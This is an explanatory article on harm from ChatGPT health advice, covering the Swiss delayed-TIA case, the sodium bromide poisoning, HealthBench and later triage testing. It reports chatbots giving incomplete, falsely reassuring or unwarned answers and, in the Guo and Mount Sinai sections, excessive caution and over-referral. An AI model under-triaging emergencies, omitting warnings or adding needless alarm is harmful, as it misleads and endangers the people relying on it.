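# Harm from ChatGPT health advice: the 2025 sodium bromide poisoning and other documented cases

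## Health questions to ChatGPT and the first published case, to mid-2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask it about health and wellness. Some people have come to harm after following its answers. In the best-known case, which his doctors published in August 2025, a 60-year-old man ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and was hospitalised with bromide poisoning. An earlier report from Switzerland, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024), described a man who stayed at home with the warning signs of a stroke.

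### How ChatGPT arrives at an answer

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment, based on the conversation so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on a vast amount of human writing and then on examples and ratings that steer the model towards answers people find helpful. This procedure doesn't require checking the finished answer against a medical reference, although newer versions of ChatGPT can search the web.

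ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, which is one reason the same question can get different replies. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Earlier messages in the chat, small changes of wording and a change of model also affect the reply. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) cites "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" as a reason why answers may be inaccurate.

ChatGPT's replies vary more for some questions than for others. In *The Potential of ChatGPT as a Self-Diagnostic Tool in Common Orthopedic Diseases* (2023), five people gave ChatGPT the same symptom descriptions on each of five days. When the symptoms were tingling fingers at night and trouble picking up small objects, ChatGPT answered carpal tunnel syndrome all 25 times. A second description, of numb hands, trouble with buttons and an unsteady walk, was meant to indicate cervical myelopathy, pressure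 on the spinal cord in the neck. For that description, one of the five people got peripheral neuropathy on the first day, a list of possibilities on the second and multiple sclerosis on the next three.

A doctor who hears an odd question will often ask why the patient wants to know. A language model will ask only if its training has made that reply likely. Otherwise it answers the text, knowing nothing else about who typed it or what that person is about to do. OpenAI treats this as a fault to reduce. Physicians who rated answers for the company found that GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from May 2026, failed to seek needed context less often than older models did. It also failed less often than other physicians who had written answers to the same conversations.

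ChatGPT has run on a succession of models, and each case is evidence about the model the patient used. The Swiss patient used GPT-3.5, the model at launch. The man who ate bromide may have used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. The lawsuits of 2026 concern GPT-4o, released in May 2024. All three models are now old, and OpenAI replaced even GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026 (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

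### What one patient's story can prove

Chatbot advice can harm users by leading them to do something dangerous, such as swallowing a chemical, or to put off care for an illness they already have. Harm from delay is harder to attribute to the chatbot. Bromide poisoning does not happen without bromide, but a man with a blood clot has it whatever he reads, and a bad answer can at most delay his treatment.

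Much of the evidence comes from case reports, each a published account of a single patient, usually by the doctors who treated him. A case report can establish that something happened, often with dates and laboratory values, but not how common it is. Nobody counts the people who asked the same question and ignored the answer, or those who went to hospital in time because of it. Doctors write up the cases that strike them as unusual, and a patient who never mentions the chatbot will not appear in any report. So a handful of published cases could mean that harm is very rare or that it mostly goes unnoticed.

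Even for the one patient, cause is a matter of judgment, since nobody can watch the same man go through the same week without ChatGPT. Four questions help with that judgment, and they apply equally to a lawsuit or a newspaper story:

1. Is there a chat log? Without one, the account rests on the user's memory. Putting the question to ChatGPT again later shows what a model can produce, which may differ from what the user read.
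2. What exactly did the model reply, including any warning that the user passed over?
3. What did the user already believe, or hope to hear?
4. Would the harm have happened anyway?

### A delayed diagnosis in Switzerland

Saenger and colleagues' patient was a 63-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, which can then travel to the brain. Four days before he arrived at the hospital emergency department in Wetzikon, near Zurich, he had undergone pulmonary vein isolation. In this procedure, a doctor passes a catheter into the heart and scars the tissue around the veins from the lungs to block the stray electrical signals that trigger the arrhythmia. He was taking his anticoagulant, rivaroxaban, as prescribed.

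He began to have spells of double vision that went away without treatment. He contacted the specialist who had done the procedure. The specialist called the spells harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

The symptoms came back. The man was not satisfied with the specialist's explanation and was already considering a stroke, but he hoped that ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation and save him a trip to hospital. He asked: "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" (Catheter ablation is the general name for procedures like his.) GPT-3.5 replied that it was possible, though not among the most common side effects, and offered three causes: medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation. It explained the last by saying that doctors may perform ablation near nerves and tissues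 associated with the eyes, although his procedure had been in the heart. The word "stroke" does not appear in the published excerpt. GPT-3.5 said it was important to inform his attending physician, then added that in most cases such disturbances "will improve on their own within a short period of time".

Relieved, he stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. A neurologist found tingling, reduced feeling and clumsiness in his left hand, which scored one point on a stroke scale that runs to 42. Neither a CT scan nor an MRI the next morning showed fresh damage to the brain. Monitoring detected another bout of atrial fibrillation, and the doctors also found a small opening between the upper chambers of his heart. In the stroke unit his remaining symptoms cleared within an hour, so they changed the working diagnosis from stroke to transient ischemic attack,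 a brief blockage of blood to the brain that can come before a full stroke. They switched his anticoagulant to apixaban and added three other drugs, including clopidogrel, which also works against clots. He went home after two days with no lasting deficit.

Saenger and colleagues had a chat log, unlike the doctors in the bromide case. They printed an excerpt with cuts, and in the caption they refer to the "final sentence" of the man's query, so he may have typed more than the single line shown.

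The log does not fully support the article's title and abstract, which refer to a delay "caused by ChatGPT" and an "erroneous ChatGPT diagnosis". ChatGPT made no diagnosis. The man asked whether something was possible, and it was. The reply's main fault was that it omitted the one cause that called for an ambulance and ended with reassurance. Given the man's actual condition, this was clearly under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the symptoms require. It is less clearly so given only the line he typed, which didn't mention his double vision or that it had returned.

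Saenger and colleagues tried a different wording: "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time ChatGPT's answer included stroke as a possibility and urged the user not to delay seeking care. They take this as a sign of how much the phrasing matters, and it is one, but they had put the word "stroke" into the question themselves. Their comparison with Google's chatbot of the time, Bard, is more telling. Given the patient's own wording, Bard listed tiny clots travelling to the brain among the possible causes and advised seeing a doctor right away. His question, vague as it was, did not make the omission inevitable. (With replies as variable as these, one answer from each chatbot is thin evidence about which was better.)

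The man suspected a stroke and was looking for a reason to think otherwise. Afterwards he called the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible" and the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". The authors suspect satisfaction bias, meaning that he stopped asking once he got the answer he wanted.

He might have waited even without ChatGPT's reply, since a specialist had already told him that the symptoms were harmless. But the specialist had also told him what to do if they returned, and when they did, he consulted ChatGPT instead. The reply probably persuaded him to do what he was already inclined to do. Waiting delayed a change in his treatment by about a day, during which he could have had a full stroke but did not. ChatGPT played no part in the attack itself, which his heart condition probably caused.

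Doctors miss these attacks too, so a patient who sees one instead of asking a chatbot may still get a wrong answer. One patient interviewed for *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke* saw a general practitioner about visual symptoms and was referred to an eye clinic. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* reports that physicians at one Japanese hospital failed to diagnose the stroke and begin treatment at first contact in 49 of 408 patients, or 12%. That rate can't be compared with ChatGPT's because it covers completed strokes in people who reached a doctor.

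### What OpenAI had in place before August 2025

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, in force from December 2024, users agreed not to rely on answers "as a substitute for professional advice", to check them for accuracy and to use them at their own sole risk. The company capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's payments for the service, as far as the law allowed. In the medical section of its separate *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI declares its services "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". That wording is from the November 2026 version, but a spokesperson pointed to the same disclaimer in August 2025, when a reporter asked about the bromide case for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI's safety teams aimed to train its products to prompt users to seek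 professional advice.

Terms like these determine who bears the risk, but they do little to help someone who is reading ChatGPT's answers and not the contract.

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well a model replies in conversations about health. This was about eight months before the company announced ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space for health questions. OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and across 26 specialties, each ending with a user message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation. TechRound gives the total as 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty.

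The score is the points earned divided by the points available. In an invented example, a checklist on chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and takes off 8 for recommending a drug without asking about other medicines. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance but recommends the drug without asking either question earns 2 points out of 15, or 0.13. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

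When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, had the best score at 0.60. xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.54, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 0.52 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI open sources HealthBench* (2025) reports a score of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is from the same generation as the model the Swiss patient consulted. A chart from OpenAI shows GPT-4o scoring zero and o3 scoring 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored below the newest models, though OpenAI conceded that doctors do not normally write chatbot-style replies.

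An average score can hide a dangerous answer, so OpenAI also ran the same questions 16 times and looked at the worst reply to each. TechRound reported that the worst score was up to a third below the average. That spread matters more than the average for a user who asks once and acts on the answer.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on the hard subset. The first figure is not comparable with o3's 60, because OpenAI now adjusts scores for length to offset the extra points that longer answers earn. By September 2026, OpenAI believed that HealthBench, the main test, was approaching a "noise ceiling", the level at which differences between models' scores stop reflecting differences in quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test built on clinicians' questions, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7.

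None of these numbers measures what people do with an answer. HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the model's task is to give "the best possible response to the user's last message". The user's side of the conversation is fixed in advance and the test ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether someone would skip the warning, ask again until the answer was comforting, or go to bed instead of to hospital. A checklist could well have given points to the answer the Swiss patient received, because it told him to inform his doctor.

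For mental health and self-harm, OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply, so the conversation can change course. These tests are closer to real use, but they still grade only the model's messages.

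## The sodium bromide poisoning reported in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, about three months after OpenAI released HealthBench, the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published the doctors' report on the man who had eaten sodium bromide. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the 60-year-old's diagnosis as bromism, or poisoning by bromide that has built up in the body. The three worked at the University of Washington in Seattle. (A later retelling, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, misdates their article to 2026.)

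### Three weeks in hospital

The man came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no medical or psychiatric history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. His vital signs, physical examination, drug screen and alcohol test were all normal, but his blood chloride was 126 mmol/L (normal range 98 to 108), his bicarbonate was high, and his phosphate was less than half the normal minimum. The doctors admitted him to monitor and correct these levels.

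He told them that he followed several dietary restrictions and distilled his own water at home. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water they offered him. The doctors considered heavy metals, among other causes, and consulted the poison control service, which helped them conclude that bromide was the most likely explanation.

Within 24 hours of admission he grew more paranoid, began to see and hear things that were not there, and tried to escape. The doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic, gradually increasing the dose to 3 mg a day. Once intravenous fluids and electrolytes had stabilised him, he moved to the psychiatric ward. He described an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet, and tests showed he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. The doctors put his low phosphate down to refeeding syndrome, a disturbance of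 blood salts that can occur when a poorly nourished person starts eating properly again. They never explained why his blood also held too much carbon dioxide.

As his mind cleared, he also told his doctors that he had recently developed acne and small red growths on his skin, and had been sleeping badly, feeling tired and slightly unsteady. He had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him, and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to cut out chloride in what the authors call a "personal experiment". After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

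Over three weeks his blood results returned to normal and his psychosis improved. The doctors tapered him off risperidone before he went home, and two weeks later he was still stable without it. That recovery makes bromide a much better explanation for his psychosis than a coincidental psychiatric illness.

### How the blood results pointed to bromide

The doctors suspected bromide before the man mentioned it. Their clue was the anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels. Positive and negative charges in blood balance. Sodium carries most of the positive charge, and chloride and bicarbonate carry most of the negative. The subtraction normally leaves a small positive number, because blood also contains negatively charged proteins and other particles that the formula leaves out. The man's sodium was 141 and his bicarbonate 36, so his gap was:

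141 − 126 − 36 = −21

His test results implied that his blood held far more negative charge than positive, which is impossible. One of the readings had to be wrong, and the most likely error was a falsely high chloride reading, which doctors call pseudohyperchloremia. Bromide, aspirin-type drugs and blood fats can all distort the chloride reading. Tests for the drugs and fats came back normal, so bromide was the remaining explanation.

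Most hospital laboratories, including the one in this case, measure chloride with an ion-selective electrode, a sensor designed to detect only chloride but which also responds to bromide. A separate test by mass spectrometry found that the man's bromide level was 1,700 mg/L (about 21 mmol/L), about 230 times the upper limit of normal, 7.3 mg/L.

That 21 matches the gap of −21 only by coincidence. If the electrode had counted each bromide ion as one chloride ion, the man's true chloride would have been 126 − 21 = 105, and his gap 141 − 105 − 36 = 0. That is still too low. The gap should have been well above normal, because bromide is a negative ion that this sum leaves out.

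According to *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar, 2023), the anion gap turns negative because bromide affects the chloride test more strongly than chloride does. Bromide replaces chloride in the body, so the total of the two should hardly change, and a test that counted each ion once would give a normal gap.

If the man's gap would otherwise have been 10, his chloride and bromide together came to roughly 141 − 36 − 10 = 95 mmol/L. Bromide made up 21 of that, so his true chloride would have been about 74, well below normal, which fits the doctors' view that he was short of chloride. The electrode read 126, which was 31 too high. It had counted the 21 mmol/L of bromide as about 52 mmol/L of chloride, or about two and a half chloride ions for each bromide ion.

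Other laboratories' electrodes inflate chloride readings more. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* (Watanabe, Shiga and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that 5 units of bromide add 20 to the chloride reading. Rayamajhi and colleagues' patient, an 82-year-old man with bromide levels of 1,100 and 1,600 mg/L, had chloride readings as high as 175 and an anion gap of −65. When they later measured his chloride by two methods at once, the electrode gave 135 and a colour-based test gave 103. *Spurious Hyperchloremia and Negative Anion Gap in a Child with Refractory Epilepsy* (Chegondi and Totapally, 2016) reports a chloride reading of 171 and a gap of −52 in a child who took potassium bromide for epilepsy. The Seattle man's reading of 126 was a weaker clue to bromide poisoning than these patients' readings.

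Eichenberger and colleagues do not say when they took the bromide sample. If they took it after the fluids had started to flush bromide out, the patient's level on arrival was above 1,700 mg/L and the estimate of two and a half is too high, but the diagnosis would still be correct.

### What bromide does, and why bromism became rare

Bromide and chloride ions have the same charge and a similar size, so the body handles them in much the same way. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that people absorb nearly all the bromide they swallow and take about 12 days to clear half of it. At a steady daily dose, bromide therefore builds up in the body until it levels off at roughly 17 times the daily intake, well within three months.

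Nobody has published how much sodium bromide the man ate. Rayamajhi and colleagues describe a trial in which volunteers took 9 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight every day for 12 weeks and reached blood levels of 340 to 390 mg/L. If levels rise in proportion to the dose, reaching 1,700 mg/L would take about 40 mg of bromide per kilogram a day. An 80 kg man would need a little over 4 g of sodium bromide a day, which is less than a teaspoonful and a believable amount for someone salting his food with it.

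He may have needed less, because cutting out chloride makes bromide more dangerous. The kidneys retain bromide in preference to chloride, and plenty of chloride helps the body excrete bromide. Bennekou and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats on normal feed showed signs of nerve poisoning at 1,348 mg of bromide per kilogram a day. On low-chloride feed, 140 mg was enough, and six rats died. Treatment uses the same principle. Intravenous salt water, given with a drug that increases urine, can cut the time needed to clear half the bromide from 12 days to under three.

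In the brain, bromide passes through the channels that nerve cells use for chloride and disturbs their electrical activity. In the rat experiment, the two highest doses replaced a quarter of the brain's chloride. Biyajima, Satoh and colleagues (2022) write in *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke’s encephalopathy* that bromide also damages cells in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. This would explain unsteadiness like the Seattle man's. Their two patients, women in Japan who had taken painkillers containing a bromine-based sedative, arrived with prolonged seizures and were left with lasting memory problems. Both had bromide levels below 1,000 mg/L. The sedative itself may have added to the damage, but the Seattle man was probably fortunate to recover as he did.

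Doctors once prescribed bromide because it quiets the nervous system. The English physician Charles Locock introduced it for hysteria and epilepsy in 1857. By 1877 the American doctor Edward Constant Seguin was lecturing to colleagues in New York on bromide poisoning, according to *The Abuse and Use of Bromides*, a report of the meeting. Anyone could also buy bromides in popular remedies such as Miles Nervine, for nerves, and Bromo-Seltzer, for headaches and hangovers.

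It is uncertain how many psychiatric admissions bromism contributed to in the early 20th century. Eichenberger and colleagues write that it was thought to contribute to up to 8%. Rayamajhi and colleagues, citing an older paper, give 8% as the share of psychiatric patients with raised bromide in their blood, which may not have been why they were admitted. The psychiatrist Packer, in *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), puts the share of admissions at 1 to 10% and adds that well-documented figures are hard to find.

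The US Food and Drug Administration removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989, and cases fell sharply. A few still occur, from supplements bought online, heavy use of cough medicine containing dextromethorphan hydrobromide, and contaminated food. In 2007, table salt that was mostly sodium bromide poisoned 467 people in Cacuaco, Angola.

Because bromism is rare, doctors can easily miss it. Packer once treated a man with diabetes who believed that an intern was arranging an alien invasion. The staff dismissed the man's high chloride reading as a laboratory error. They found the cause only when Packer asked about the patient's constant belching and his wife took a bottle of Bromo-Seltzer out of her purse. He was drinking six or seven bottles a day.

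### ChatGPT's part

Eichenberger and colleagues had no chat log and do not say whether they asked the man for one. They inferred from the timing that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but published no dates, so readers cannot check the inference. Everything known about the exchange comes from the man's own account, which he gave at least three months afterwards, while recovering from psychosis.

The case report gives his account in one ambiguous sentence, which says that, from what he had read in ChatGPT, bromide could take the place of chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The remark about cleaning may be something he remembered from ChatGPT, or it may be the doctors' own comment. A news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, follows the first reading and describes him as eating bromide despite what he had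 read. Live Science's original story follows the second. The word "likely" sounds more like a doctor's guess than a patient's memory, but it doesn't settle the question. If ChatGPT did mention cleaning, the man ignored a strong hint that bromide was not food; otherwise, he may have had no hint at all.

The doctors then asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning. GPT-3.5 also did not ask why they wanted to know, which the doctors presumed a medical professional would do.

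This makes the man's story believable, but it does not show that ChatGPT recommended bromide as food, because the question, as reported, mentions neither food nor salt. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, since bromide and chloride ions are similar and can replace each other in many compounds. The case report argues that a medical expert would have been unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. That is surely right if the patient explains what he is looking for, but nobody knows whether this man did. The report's phrase "decontextualized information" describes the problem better than its warning about "scientific inaccuracies", because ChatGPT's reply to the reported question could be accurate and still dangerous to someone planning a meal.

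The man had decided on his own to remove chloride from his diet before he turned to ChatGPT. Packer suspects that he already had paranoid tendencies or an unhealthy fixation on pure food, and says that he distilled his water because he feared contamination. But Eichenberger and colleagues mention the distilling without giving a reason or a date, so he could have started it after he began taking bromide.

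ChatGPT's most likely contribution was naming the chemical. The man might have found it elsewhere, since any chemistry textbook discusses bromide alongside chloride, and he still had to buy it and eat it for three months. But people are unlikely to season food with sodium bromide unless something suggests it. A clear warning that it is poisonous might have stopped him, since he was doing this for his health.

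### How the press told it

The case report uses the word "influenced" in its title, and its text states only that AI "can potentially contribute" to preventable harm. Many journalists were less careful. Packer quotes a *New York Post* headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" that put a man in hospital. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism's *Man Follows ChatGPT’s Advice and Poisons Himself* that ChatGPT had advised the man that sodium bromide could be an effective substitute. The headline of Popular Science's *Man develops psychosis following ChatGPT’s salt-free diet* attributes the whole diet to ChatGPT, although the article uses the word "allegedly". According to Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis*, the man was "apparently told that chloride could be safely swapped with bromide", but the case report gives no basis for the word "safely".

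Some medical and science writers also went further than the evidence. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025), a blog post calling for safety standards, says the man asked for a substitute for sodium chloride and received "a recommendation for sodium bromide". Live Science later wrote that the doctors asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, which would have been a far more damning test than the one the doctors describe.

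In December 2025, Packer argued that newspapers had sensationalised a sober article and presented an old disease as news, when ordinary human mistakes do just as much harm and attract fewer clicks. The complaint about tone is fair, but other ways of getting bromism, such as drinking Bromo-Seltzer by the bottle, have no bearing on whether ChatGPT should have warned this man. In summarising the case, Packer also wrote that AI "recommended" the swap, and that the blood results pointed to bromism only once the doctors knew what the man had been eating. Eichenberger and colleagues, however, describe diagnosing it from those results.

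### Putting the question to chatbots again

Journalists at the technology site 404 Media covered the case in *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* and tried to recreate the man's exchange. By Al-Sibai's account, they asked ChatGPT several questions, including "what can chloride be replaced with?" It answered that other halide ions could often replace chloride and listed sodium bromide. It then asked for more context, which GPT-3.5 had not done for the doctors, but it never warned against using the compound.

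Al-Sibai does not name the model, and the quoted question again leaves out food. Al-Sibai concludes that ChatGPT seemed not to know that people mainly use sodium chloride as table salt, but a question about "chloride" is a poor test of that. The better criticism is that ChatGPT named a toxic compound and left the warning for a follow-up that the user might never send.

By October 2026, chatbots' answers had improved. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, asked four chatbots the salt question and five of the most common health questions people ask AI. None repeated the bromide error. Illingworth judged the answers good and said the remaining problem was what they left out, which readers can't easily notice. But the original chat is missing, so the man's question can only be reconstructed, and a chatbot that handles a plain question about salt could still fail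 on one about replacing chloride. The chatbots may also have done well on the salt question because the case had been in the news for more than a year.

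## OpenAI's responses and the dispute over how common harm is, August 2025 to late 2026

### What OpenAI said and changed

In August 2025, OpenAI replied to Live Science about the bromide case by pointing to its terms and safety training. The article reports no comment from OpenAI on what ChatGPT had told the man. When Live Science retold the case later, it asked OpenAI again but published before getting a reply. The later article quoted a clause that asks users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to exercise "independent professional judgment" in decisions about a patient. That clause is meant for clinicians and has no bearing on the man's decision about his own diet.

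Chatbot makers have dropped a simpler safeguard, the standard notice that a chatbot is not a doctor, as O'Donnell reported in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told O'Donnell that removing the notices might be a way to win users' trust, and that people already trust chatbots too much on health. Notices alone would not have solved the problem, since the Swiss patient stayed at home even though GPT-3.5 told him to inform his doctor.

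OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after the bromide case report appeared. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* called it "our best model yet for health-related questions". The model scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of OpenAI's health test, compared with 31.6% for o3. OpenAI also said the model could adapt its answers to the user's context, knowledge and location, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI releases new model with health focus*. The release had little to do with the case report, since a model takes much longer than two days to build, but HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* put "Bad health advice" and "ChatGPT 5 'highly reliable' for healthcare" side by side in one headline.

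That autumn, a rumour spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. It concerned OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October and forbade giving people "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably qualified professional took part. These rules apply to people who use OpenAI's services and don't determine how the model replies. OpenAI called the rumour false and said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. The Decoder also found that earlier versions of the policy already had a line about licensed advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand health information.

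OpenAI said it made the update to have one set of rules for all its products. The new wording, which it had posted by 3 October, does not refer to the bromide case. In *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, one commentator told Bloomberg Government that the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Government asked about its intent.

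The misreading was understandable, because someone asking ChatGPT about their own rash could seem to be breaking the rule. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are clearer. They ban "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional's involvement, and they forbid anyone to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), doesn't specifically mention the new wording.

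OpenAI took a bigger step with ChatGPT Health. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 January, announced a separate space in ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI opened it to a small group from a waiting list and excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said it had worked with physicians for two years on what makes a health answer helpful or harmful, so that work began well before the bromide case became public.

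The early users had more than 70% of their ChatGPT health conversations outside the separate space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). When OpenAI began offering the product to all adult users in the United States on 23 July, it therefore let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. Neither announcement mentions anyone harmed by ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI may have had such cases in mind, but it cited demand and feedback from testers as its reasons.

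Access to medical records could fix a weakness of general chatbots. The physician Robert Wachter wrote in *ChatGPT Health*, about the July launch, that he had hesitated to recommend them partly because they usually answered without knowing the patient's history. A sore throat, for example, can mean something different in someone with a weak immune system than in a healthy person.

Between the two launches, in June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of health replies with at least one suspected factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and at a billion replies a week those end points differ by about 26 million replies a week. Physicians who rated answers for OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs, or failed to refer people to care, less often than older models and other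 physicians did. Those failures are closer than factual errors to what went wrong in the Swiss case, where every sentence of the reply could have been accurate.

### Few cases or few records

Few cases have been published, and people disagree about what that means. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that the institutions responsible for public health can't see most of the harm. They say that a doctor's advice is recorded in the patient's chart, a harmful drug is reported to a public register, and a misleading advertisement stays where regulators can find it, whereas a chatbot's advice usually leaves no trace outside the company that runs the chatbot.

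They also argue that people may not connect the harm they suffer to the chatbot. Someone who was wrongly reassured may get a diagnosis months later and never think of the chat. A confident, well-written answer gives no sign that it is wrong, so errors that would otherwise lead to complaints go unreported. The people most exposed, such as those with no regular doctor, are also the least likely to be followed up. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, a system that collects reports of harm as drug regulators do, and access for independent researchers.

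The bromide case supports part of this. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only because he recovered enough to tell them, and they never saw the conversation. But DeVerna and colleagues go too far when they write that no record exists outside the platform. ChatGPT users can export their whole history, and the Swiss patient's doctors printed part of his chat. The more serious gap is that nobody routinely asks for these records. (DeVerna and colleagues also describe the bromide patient as following the chatbot's advice, which the case report doesn't establish.)

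If most harm goes unrecorded, the known cases are a minimum, but that doesn't tell anyone how far above it the true number lies.

One argument against alarm is that published injuries are very few relative to use. By July 2026, OpenAI was counting more than 300 million people a week with health questions, and only a handful of injuries had been published. Many of the questions are also harmless. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* is mainly critical, but it lists useful low-risk tasks such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. Some people who use AI for health advice would otherwise have asked nobody. In a US survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65% of such users said a major reason was getting information quickly, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things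 up in private.

However, a low rate of harm can still mean that many people are harmed. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of those weekly users came to serious harm each week. That would be 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year, yet a doctor could go a whole career without knowingly meeting one of them.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that excessive warnings from chatbots can hurt people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who may check their bodies or seek reassurance again and again. One of their test questions describes chest pain that had been found benign more than 20 times. Most people with chest pain should get help quickly, but another list of alarming possibilities could worsen this user's illness. Guo and colleagues also describe physical consequences, including needless tests, skin damage from excessive cleaning, and a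 fear of contamination that keeps people away from clinics. They suspect that some of the caution protects companies from liability more than it protects users.

They have little evidence for their argument. In August 2025, they put 21 questions to GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen. Two of the authors, both with current or past OCD, supplied the questions, and one of them labelled the replies. A second person checked ten of the replies. The two agreed only half the time, no better than chance, on whether a reply encouraged "what if" thinking. The authors present the test as a demonstration, and it did not measure anyone's anxiety or later behaviour. Harm from too much caution is therefore as poorly counted as harm from too little.

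Still, they are right that there is a trade-off. A chatbot that sent everyone to an emergency department would never miss a stroke, but it would be useless. Chatbots should be judged by whether they can tell emergencies from other cases.

### How often replies are unsafe

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested this in early 2026, soon after ChatGPT Health opened. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine, and presented each case under 16 different conditions, which produced 960 replies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that it recommended less urgent care than the case required in 52% of the emergencies. The patients in some of these cases had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or were close to respiratory failure, and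 ChatGPT Health advised them to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department.

It was also too cautious with non-urgent cases, judging only 35% of them correctly. Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, took this to mean that it was sending people to seek care they didn't need. It did best on the cases in between. One of the journal's reviewers thought, according to the peer-review file, that this tendency towards the middle probably came from the mix of examples in the model's training data.

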